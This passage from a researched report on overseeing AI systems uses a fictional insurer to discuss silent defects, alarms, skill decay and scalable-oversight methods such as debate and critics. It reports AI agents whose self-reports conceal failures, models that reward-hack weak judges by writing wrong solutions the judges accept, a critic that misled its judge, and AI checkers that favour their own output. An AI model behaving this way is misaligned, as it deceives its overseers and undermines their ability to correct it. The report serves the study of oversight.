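| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
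| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects, including two that they fixed without going through all the earlier stages. People did extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains little of the failure to fix the rest. The biggest drop came at the next stage, where the checking in 23 tasks was generic, such as rerunning an old example or telling the agent to "check" its work. In five others, the participant had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

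A manager would have learned almost nothing by asking these participants how sure they were. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, or 79 percent, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, after they had seen their results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Time was a clearer sign, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others. When they caught the defect, they also spent more of the time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking.

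More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company that assigns oversight of an agent to its most enthusiastic AI users, assuming they know its weaknesses, may be using the wrong criterion.

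The experiment also suggests that the extra vigilance people show after a visible failure fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more successes would have raised the figure to 27 percent. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, from one where participants fixed 8 percent of defects to one where they fixed 75 percent, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The researchers call the result suggestive, and it is consistent with what Bainbridge expected of operators whose machine has been working properly.

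These exercises were short, with planted defects and nothing at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. A professional reviewing code for a bank might do better, but would also have far more code to review and would probably find defects much less often than in one task out of three.

### Remedies, and when each one fits

Telling people to pay more attention addresses none of these problems. The remedies below change the job or the machine instead.

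| Remedy | When it fits | Where it fails | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Somebody can define the fault in advance and there is time to respond | Unforeseen faults; too many false alarms; a broken alarm | A warning when the average payment jumps |
| Visible failure | The system can detect that it is missing something | Errors that the system doesn't detect | A claim stays unpaid if the AI couldn't open a document |
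| Check aimed at a named risk | People know which errors matter and can test for each in minutes | New kinds of error | Compare the invoice date with the record of phone calls |
| Shared control | Recovery needs someone who knows the current situation | Faults that develop in seconds; it also costs labour | Handlers decide one ordinary claim in ten themselves |
| Automatic shutdown | Stopping is simple, cheap and safe | Anything that must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight | Payments wait overnight if the total is out of range |

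Alarms can help when attention fails, and Bainbridge thought that anyone who must notice an unlikely event quickly needs them. She also warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. If the insurer's warning sounds falsely on 5 percent of days and a real fault occurs once a year, the manager will hear about 12 false alarms and one real one in 250 working days, and may learn to ignore them. Somebody also has to notice if the alarm stops working, so Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms" where necessary. The insurer could have the warning system send a test signal every morning to a separate program, which telephones the manager if the signal doesn't arrive.

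Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". People's performance often declines gradually as conditions get harder, and engineers had counted this as an advantage over machines. She thought gradual decline was bad in a machine, because the person monitoring it can notice a sudden stop much more easily than a slow deterioration.

AI agents can fail in ways that are very hard to see. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's reports on its own work can be misleading and can conceal failures. If the insurer's AI couldn't open a plumber's invoice and settled the claim from the customer's estimate without reporting this, the decision would look just like the other 479. The insurer could make this failure visible by using ordinary software, which doesn't depend on the AI's account, to hold any claim with an unopened document.

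Showing people more of what an automated system is doing may be less useful than it sounds. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that the extra information helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. A further experiment did not show the same benefits when the automation carried out procedures by itself, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

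Checks aimed at named risks follow most directly from the coding experiment, where people checked a lot but often checked the wrong thing. The instruction "Review this claim" encourages a general look, while "Does the date on the invoice agree with what the customer told us on the phone?" directs the handler to where Ines found a problem. The six-step search for hidden work produces the list of risks that such checks need. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could also show which requirements a passed test has left untested, though they didn't try this. However, a list of risks made from past errors contains no new ones, and a handler who checks everything on it may feel more confident than they should.

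Shared control keeps a person involved in the work, so they have an up-to-date understanding of it when they need one. The evidence on how to share control is mixed. Bainbridge cites Ephrath and Young, who found that people did better by hand when they controlled a single variable, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests that a machine should help most when the person is busiest. In practice people may do the reverse. An observer in 1972 wrote that operators let the computer do most of the work when things were quiet and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Everyone also has to know which tasks the person is doing and which the computer is doing, or a task can be missed, as can happen between two colleagues.

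The lumberjack experiments suggest one way to divide the work. If it matters a lot that people can take over, the machine can gather and analyse the information while a person still chooses the action. For the insurer, this would mean that handlers decide every claim from a file the AI has prepared. The insurer would probably need more than six handlers, so this arrangement makes sense only if they might really have to take over in a hurry. Having handlers decide one ordinary claim in ten would cost less, and would at least remind them what a normal claim looks like, since they otherwise see only the hardest ones.

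Bainbridge advised letting the machine shut itself down when stopping is simple and cheap. This applies to the insurer, since customers lose little if their money arrives a day late. An operator can handle the shutdown of a plant whose condition changes slowly, because there are several minutes to work out what is happening. Some nuclear reactor faults develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond, so a reliable automatic response is essential, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

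These remedies work better together. The overnight hold gives the insurer about 16 hours to act instead of one, the alarm alerts somebody to a problem during that time, and a handler who has decided some of that day's claims will understand the problem sooner.

### Rules that require a human overseer

Many laws and policies address the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 government policies of this kind. Margondai and colleagues report his conclusion that people largely cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that such policies can legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. For example, an agency might buy an unreliable algorithm that it might otherwise have rejected, because an official will review each result.

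Green surveyed policies, so his count of 41 shows how common the requirement is, not how often overseers fail. The evidence that they fail comes from research like that described above, which is strongest for rare faults, fast decisions and reviewers who have less information than the machine. A caseworker with an hour for each file and information the algorithm lacks is in a much better position to catch errors.

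Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the most important of these rules. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and in assessing credit applications, but probably not the insurer's household claims. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or reverse what it does.

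Some of these requirements are easier to meet than others. A provider can build a stop button, and an employer can give a named person the authority to press it. Both are worth having, as the insurer found when it realised that only the manager could stop the payments. But neither the provider nor the employer can ensure that this person stays alert. The Act requires overseers to guard against a bias that affected experienced radiologists, and Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like this barely address whether anyone can realistically do so at each decision.

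The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 14 would take effect for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company needs to check which date now applies to its type of system.

Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set standards for how well people and machines perform together, such as the share of errors they detect, instead of rules about who must be present. An insurer could measure that share by planting errors. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operator awake, because the operator would stop trusting it. The insurer avoids most of that problem if it tells its handlers about planted claims and blocks the payments. If a rule required only that a person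 oversee every payment run, the insurer could comply by putting a name on a rota, and Tom's successor could tick the box at 3 pm without reading the total. A successor who did that would fail within a month if the rule instead required him to stop nine out of ten planted faults before 4 pm.

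## Keeping the skills that monitoring depends on

Tom can see that a day's payments are £120,000 too high because he settled claims for years and knows roughly what a stormy Tuesday should cost. An insurer that hands most claims to an AI system can lose this knowledge. Tom may get rusty because he no longer settles claims, his successor may never have settled any, or Tom may leave, as experienced engineers left Ford.

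Unused skills can fade within weeks, but nobody notices until someone has to do the job by hand. It is even harder to notice that a newcomer lacks the skills, because their work looks fine from the first day as long as the AI is right. Skills are also lost when people leave, at a rate that depends on staff turnover. If 15 percent of the insurer's six remaining handlers leave each year, fewer than three of them will still be there after five years (6 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 2.7).

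A review of 58 studies, *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), describes the effect of such a loss at a chemical plant in the path of Hurricane Harvey. The operators prepared for the storm, but none of the experienced ones could remember how bad the plant's earlier severe floods had been, because the people who had seen the worst one had either left or forgotten it. The operators could not keep the plant's chemicals cool enough, and the resulting fire endangered people up to a mile and a half away.

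### Two weeks without practice

Frank and Kluge, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, measured how fast people forget a procedure they rarely use. For *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (2018), they taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. In the simplest version, a student had three minutes to carry out 13 steps in a fixed order, such as opening a valve and waiting until a tank held 200 litres, while checking the level of another tank every 50 seconds. Initial training took two hours.

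A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. Some practised the start-up four more times with the manual. Others did it once without the manual, as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The rest did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. After another week, everyone had to start the plant without help. The table shows how many litres of purified gas they produced on average.

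| Start-up procedure | No refresher | Practice | Single test | Exercises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 steps in a fixed order | 83 | 207 | 135 | 113 |
| Last steps depend on a temperature | 19 | 106 | 160 | 1 |
| Two sequences at once | 44 | 294 | 159 | 157 |

The students who got no refresher had produced 337, 396 and 490 litres at the end of their training, so their output fell by 75 to 95 percent. These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because they compare each student's best of four attempts with a single attempt two weeks later, and because anyone who ran out of time before the last step produced little or nothing. Comparing the groups with each other is fairer. Over all three procedures, students who had any refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and those who had practised made the fewest. On the second procedure, though, the refreshers as a group didn't produce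 a statistically significant gain in output.

The most important result for oversight is how often students checked the other tank. On the fixed procedure, students without a refresher made on average 1.9 of the three required checks after training, but only 0.3 two weeks later. Among those who had practised, the average fell from 1.8 to 1.2. Students who were struggling to remember the next valve had apparently stopped looking at the gauge.

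Stress has a similar effect. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) tested 76 students on the fixed procedure, again after a two-week gap. Half of them first had to do a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17, in front of a camera and two unfriendly people in white coats. The stressed students produced as much as the others but did worse at checking the tank. A worker whose manager is standing behind them in an emergency may likewise complete the main task but neglect the checks.

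All these students were beginners with two hours of training, and Frank and Kluge warn against applying their results to gaps of months or years. A handler with ten years' experience won't forget three-quarters of the job in two weeks. The 2022 review covers experiments with gaps of up to three years, averaging 17 weeks, and concludes that even minor refreshers help.

### Pilots who could fly but lost track of the flight

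Airline pilots are a better comparison for experienced staff. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft whose computers handle navigation.

These pilots had mostly kept the skill of smooth manual control, which Bainbridge had worried people would lose if they only watched. When they flew by hand from the basic instruments as they approached the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

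The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. The others could still operate the radios, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the flight in this way is "flat-out intellectual work".

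The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments, then made some of the instruments fail. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did compare. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

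The experiment can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them years earlier. A 1971 study described by Casner and colleagues tested trainees before and after four months without flying. They kept most of their ability to control the aircraft but got significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. This matches the pattern in the experiment, and it is a problem for monitoring, which depends much more on understanding the situation than on manual skill.

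Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors. Perhaps pilots keep their skills by following what the computer is doing, though people who daydream may simply make more mistakes.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious spots on the screen, and it was on or off depending on the date. The doctors found adenomas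 in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations on days without AI in the three months after.

Critics point out that the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but other differences may remain. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

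Margondai and colleagues relay another objection, that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportion as the main result, and it wasn't significant only because the number varied more between patients. The number of advanced adenomas supports the objection better, because it didn't change. But advanced adenomas were rare in both periods, so the study could have missed a substantial fall.

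A more serious doubt is that about two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. The centre with the highest starting rate also had the largest fall. That could happen if some doctors had an unusually good autumn, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centres.

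The doctors were also still doing 47 percent of their examinations without AI. People who do a task that often are unlikely to forget how within three months. If the AI did cause the fall, it probably made the doctors look less attentively, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest the doctors became less focused. In that case more manual work wouldn't necessarily help, since they were already doing plenty.

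A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), compared 4,712 patients at one centre over the three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates did especially well. The study left out examinations by novices, and one centre may not be typical.

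In mid-2026 Margondai and colleagues still counted the Polish study as the only field evidence of its kind. In the big new study that year, researchers compared more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals but didn't test what the doctors could do once the AI was off. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that hospitals with the AI devices raised their detection rate from 50.7 to 54.9 percent, while the rate at hospitals without them fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent. For a hospital that almost never switches the AI off, the American result is probably more important than the Polish one.

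### Beginners who never learn the work

An editorial on the American study, which Calafiore summarises, warns that the AI could be a crutch for trainees, hiding a lack of skill until somebody takes it away.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has tested this with programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete a short task with a Python library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant and finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. On a quiz straight afterwards, they averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for those who had worked by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had let it write everything. The experiment covered only one session, so it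 can't show whether those who scored lower would have caught up.

Being weak at finding errors matters for oversight. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners missed far more of the coding agent's silent defects than advanced programmers did. Mitchell and colleagues add that experienced people can be beginners too, such as a software developer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

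Companies have long trained people by giving them easy work, which AI takes over first. Suppose a new claims handler must decide 1,000 ordinary claims before she can reliably recognize an unusual one. At 45 minutes each, that takes 750 hours, or about five months. If the AI decides nearly all the ordinary claims and leaves her ten a month, reaching 1,000 takes more than eight years. IBM gave this as one reason for continuing to hire juniors. A company that stops hiring them won't notice the harm for years, because its experienced staff can still handle whatever the juniors can't.

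### Calculators, and skills that can go

People have predicted this kind of harm before and been wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. They also cite an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people use more technology.

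Generative AI may be different because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, though Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with little support so far. The calculator studies also don't establish what happens to the skills of someone who monitors an AI, because a pupil with a calculator still chooses which numbers to divide, while a handler who only approves the AI's decisions makes no comparable choice.

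An organisation can safely lose a skill if nobody will need it at short notice, either to take over from the machine or to notice that the machine is wrong. No handler needs to add up invoices by hand, because any computer can do it. The insurer could also give up knowledge that it can relearn or hire before any harm is done. Because payments are held overnight, it has 16 hours to find someone who understands an unusual policy.

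Knowing how to take over when the AI system fails may be of little use if the team is too small. Without the system, the insurer's 168 daily claims need 84 hours of work, and its six handlers have only 42. Even if they had forgotten nothing, their backlog would grow by a full day's work every day. Unless the insurer can borrow staff, the handlers need their skill mainly for checking, which they do daily, and much less for taking over.

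### How many hours of manual work to keep

To calculate how much practice a team needs, the insurer can decide which kinds of case every handler must stay familiar with and how often:

hours a month = people × kinds of case × repetitions a month × hours per case.

Suppose there are five kinds of ordinary claim, and each of the six handlers should decide two of each kind by hand every month. The team would then decide 60 claims by hand each month, which would take 26 hours at 26 minutes per claim.

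This keeps them used to normal claims but not practised at spotting bad ones. If 2 percent of claims contain a problem, a handler who decides ten a month will meet one about every five months. The insurer can add two invented difficult cases per handler each month, at 45 minutes each, which takes another 9 hours. The monthly total of 35 hours is 4 percent of the team's working time. At £20 an hour, it costs £8,400 a year, less than 5 percent of the £180,000 that the cut saves in wages.

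| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Cost at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular manual work | Rust | 26 hours a month | Few unusual cases |
| Simulated cases | Rust, especially in rare situations | 9 hours a month, plus writing the cases | People may learn only the familiar ones |
| Rotation | Rust, and dependence on one person | Slower work after each change | Each person practises each task less often |
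| Junior posts | Newcomers without skill, and later departures | 750 hours, or £15,000, for each junior | The junior may leave |
| Recording experts' reasoning | Departures | About £1,500 for six interviews | Records go out of date, and reading isn't practice |

Simulators have the most evidence behind them. Regulators already require regular refreshers in aviation, nuclear power and shipping. *What should I do now?* reports that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. In that study, 24 trainee technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. But the practice scenarios must vary. In the 747 simulator, pilots who had sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, and Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

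Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect people's attention, but it also spreads knowledge. An operator at a chemical plant, quoted in the 2022 review, wanted supervisors to plan shifts so that "everyone does everything regularly so that the knowledge doesn't get lost". If Tom's check of the totals rotated among three handlers, his departure would matter less. If all six took turns, each would do it about three or four times a month, which may be too rarely to get a feel for what is normal.

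Recording what experts know takes little effort, and a good description of the earlier flood might have been enough at the chemical plant that flooded. A written explanation helps less with doubts like the ones Ines had about an invoice, because a newcomer can read it and still not notice the next odd date. The recordings are more useful as material for simulated cases, where the newcomer has to find the problem before reading how Ines found it.

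Two repetitions a month is a guess, because none of these studies tested claims handlers. The insurer could test how long its six handlers can go without practice by taking them off manual claims, two for one month, two for two months and two for three, then giving them all the same 20 planted cases. With so few people, only a large drop would mean much, but a handler who used to catch 16 of the 20 and now catches 9 has gone too long without practice.

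## Whether AI can do the checking itself

Even with regular practice, the insurer's six claims handlers can't read everything on the day of a storm. A second AI system could check all 480 of the first one's decisions in minutes, without the lapses that boredom causes in people. The insurer would then have to find out whether the second system checks well.

An experienced assessor with enough time can usually establish the right answer on a household insurance claim. Scalable oversight deals with work where this kind of checking is too slow, too expensive or impossible. Researchers worry about such work mainly because of how developers train AI. People or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training makes both more common.

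An office can have the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into training. If a tired handler approves a forged invoice and the developer trains the next version on handlers' approvals, that version learns to pay forged invoices.

### A critic that points out flaws

In the simplest method, one AI system produces an answer, another critiques it, and a judge reads the answer and the critique and decides whether to accept the answer. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI. In 2022, Saunders and others found that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, although AI critics sometimes invent problems.

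*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote the answers and played the critic, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers without a critic, using only the stronger model's defence of its own answer.

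In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 14 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. One of these gains shrank to 7 points with simpler instructions. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked answers much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise.

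Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and computers can verify the answers to these tasks, which isn't true of most office work. But the result suggests that before the insurer buys a critic, it can test whether the critic spots bad claims better than the handlers do and whether the handlers check its critiques. They can check a critique only if it names something specific, such as the date on an invoice. Further rounds of argument added nothing in the experiment, so one critique per claim may be enough.

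### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

In debate, a method Irving and others proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers. They reply to each other, usually for a few rounds, and then a judge picks a side. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people across five versions of the experiment. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, and those in the basic debate version then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

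Debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement under debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two options. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about one time in eleven. The best human result came from combining the separate votes of people in small groups and giving confident people more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Accuracy did not improve further when people discussed the debate before deciding. An insurer that wants three opinions on a difficult claim should probably collect them separately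 before any meeting.

AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Today's leading models are stronger than any of these judges, but the method has to work when the judge is weaker than the systems it is judging.

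A handler who reads one AI recommendation and approves it is in much the same position as the people with a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that the person may also make mistakes when checking. In earlier experiments it summarises, many people judged wrongly because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But researchers usually make the adviser in such experiments defend the wrong answer half the time. If the insurer's AI is right on 98 percent of claims, a handler who always agrees with it contributes nothing but is also right on 98 percent of them.

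### Breaking the work into parts

Another approach is to split a judgment that is too hard to check into smaller ones that can be checked. The insurer could replace "Should we pay this £4,200 claim?" with separate questions about whether the policy was in force, whether it covers burst pipes, whether the invoice adds up and whether the plumber could have come on that date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, to Leike and others in 2018. In this method, AI systems trained on human preferences help evaluate more capable ones, which then help evaluate the next.

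*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to disputes. Two AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify, instead of trying to win. The paper argues that debate demands too much of such a judge, who has to see through a skilled debater's persuasion.

But small errors can add up. If a decision depends on 20 separate answers and each check is 99 percent reliable, the chance that all 20 checks are right is 82 percent (0.99²⁰), assuming their errors are independent. The list of questions can also be incomplete. Until Ines explained why she had stopped the plumber's payment, nobody at the insurer would have thought to compare an invoice with a phone call.

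### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Developers can also train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's judgments and hope the model learns what the supervisor was trying to reward. It may instead learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the ratings. A model practised competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model without the answer key rated its solutions. The solutions improved at first, but later the share of correct answers fell while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

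The researchers then trained the same model to also play a critic, rewarding the critic more when the judge rejected a solution. With this debate setup, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic. Training with the real answer key reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Debate also largely prevented the later decline in accuracy, which is probably more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

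In early trials, the critic exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, which won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated faults. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment in which Wells and others found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

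The best-known earlier work is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and others at OpenAI. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than the model that produced the labels, but worse than GPT-4 could have done if trained on correct labels.

Whether the strong model can overcome mistakes in its training labels depends on the kind of mistake. If a trainee at the insurer mislabels one claim in twenty at random, a model trained on thousands of her decisions may still learn the right rule. But if she approves every forged invoice because she never hears the phone calls, her labels consistently train the model to approve them too.

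### A test that can miss the missing context

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether any of these methods works. It is now known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

1. Choose a task that experts can judge reliably and non-experts can't.
2. Have the non-experts supervise the model, using the oversight method under test and no help from experts.
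3. Ask experts to score the results.
4. Compare them with what the model achieves under the experts' own supervision.

If the non-experts come close to the experts' result, the method may also help experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. Bowman and others ran an early version of this test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They gave people an unreliable chat assistant and questions with known answers. People using the assistant did better than it did alone and better than they had done without it.

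This test has a weakness when oversight is hidden. Suppose the insurer takes 100 old claims, four of which it should have refused. Three have faults that show in the file: a wrong total, an expired policy and a duplicate invoice. The fourth has a forged invoice, and the only evidence is a remark the customer made on the phone. New recruits working with the AI system find the first three. Two experienced assessors, given only the same files, find the same three and give the recruits full marks.

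Ines would have caught all four errors at her own desk, because she took the phone call. So once in use, the system misses one in four of the errors the old office caught, perhaps including the most expensive one.

The AI passes the test because the assessors have to work without the context their expertise depends on. The insurer can reduce this problem by letting them phone people, ask colleagues and check other records as they normally would, and by recording each time they do. It can also score decisions against what later proved to be true.

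*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) starts from a similar difficulty, in which the user can't fully state what they want or check the result, so the method has to help them express it. That may work when somebody has the missing context and the right question would prompt them to share it. It wouldn't reveal Dana's glance at a colleague's refund, because a sandwiching test consists of tasks, and nobody had given her the task of checking that refund.

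### Two AI checkers with the same blind spot

Adding more AI checkers may not solve the problem. Suppose the insurer's AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 claims, and a checker catches 14 of them. It misses five because they depend on phone calls it can't access, and it overlooks the sixth. The table shows which errors would remain after adding different second checkers.

| Second checker | Its catch rate on all 20 errors | Errors left |
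|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 |
| Another AI, if its misses were unrelated to the first one's | 70% | 1.8 |
| Another AI that can't see the phone calls either | 70% | 5.1 |
| A busy handler who knows about the calls | 50% | 3 |
| An AI with the call records | 93% | 0.4 |

A third AI checker without the call records would still leave five errors uncaught. The handler is the worst checker in the table, but adding her helps more than adding a second AI without the call records. Giving the AI the call records would help most, if they let it spot those five errors as reliably as the rest.

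Real AI systems do share blind spots, though probably not this completely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The overlap was greater between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from one provider, so buying the checker from another company may not help much. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors.

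A different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specially for making decisions were wrong in largely the same places. One possible cause was "unstated conventions", though the study couldn't separate it from the others. If human graders follow a rule that isn't in the written instructions, every AI judge that follows those instructions will make the same mistake, and adding more judges won't correct it. The graders' reliance on an unwritten rule resembles hidden oversight.

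Using different models as judges still has some value. When Carro and colleagues let seven different AI judges discuss a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent. Seven copies of one model got slightly worse after discussion, though that could be chance. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, but less often in the mixed panels.

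An AI that checks its own work has the most obvious reason to miss the errors it made. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on the group's own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Cognitive Bleed's *AI Research Briefs* describes an older experiment, by Laurito and others, in which GPT-4 chose AI-written summaries of scientific papers over human ones 77 percent of the time. Those AI summaries may have been better. Epoch's result is stronger evidence of bias because the human work was better. To guard against this bias, an insurer could use a separate checker, conceal from it who or what made each decision, and plant errors in both the AI's decisions and the handlers'.

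### Which hidden work an AI checker can take over

No study has tested AI on all six kinds of hidden work, so the verdicts below are judgments. They assume a current leading model with access to the insurer's records.

| Kind of hidden work | Can an AI checker do it now? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a case is unusual | Partly | Past cases for comparison, and people to report what never reaches the records |
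| Supplying missing context | Only context that somebody has recorded | Call records and notes on builders |
| Catching others' errors | Largely, when the file contains enough evidence | Access to other people's work, such as colleagues' refunds |
| Repairing the damage | The corrections and letters, but not every upset customer | Authority to change payments, and a person on call |
| Deciding to stop or escalate | It depends heavily on the model | Firm rules for holding payments, and someone to receive the case |
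| Passing knowledge on | Recorded knowledge, if somebody asks | Up-to-date notes, and experts willing to add to them |

The insurer could start by having AI catch errors. AI can compare each invoice with all earlier ones, which no handler has time to do.

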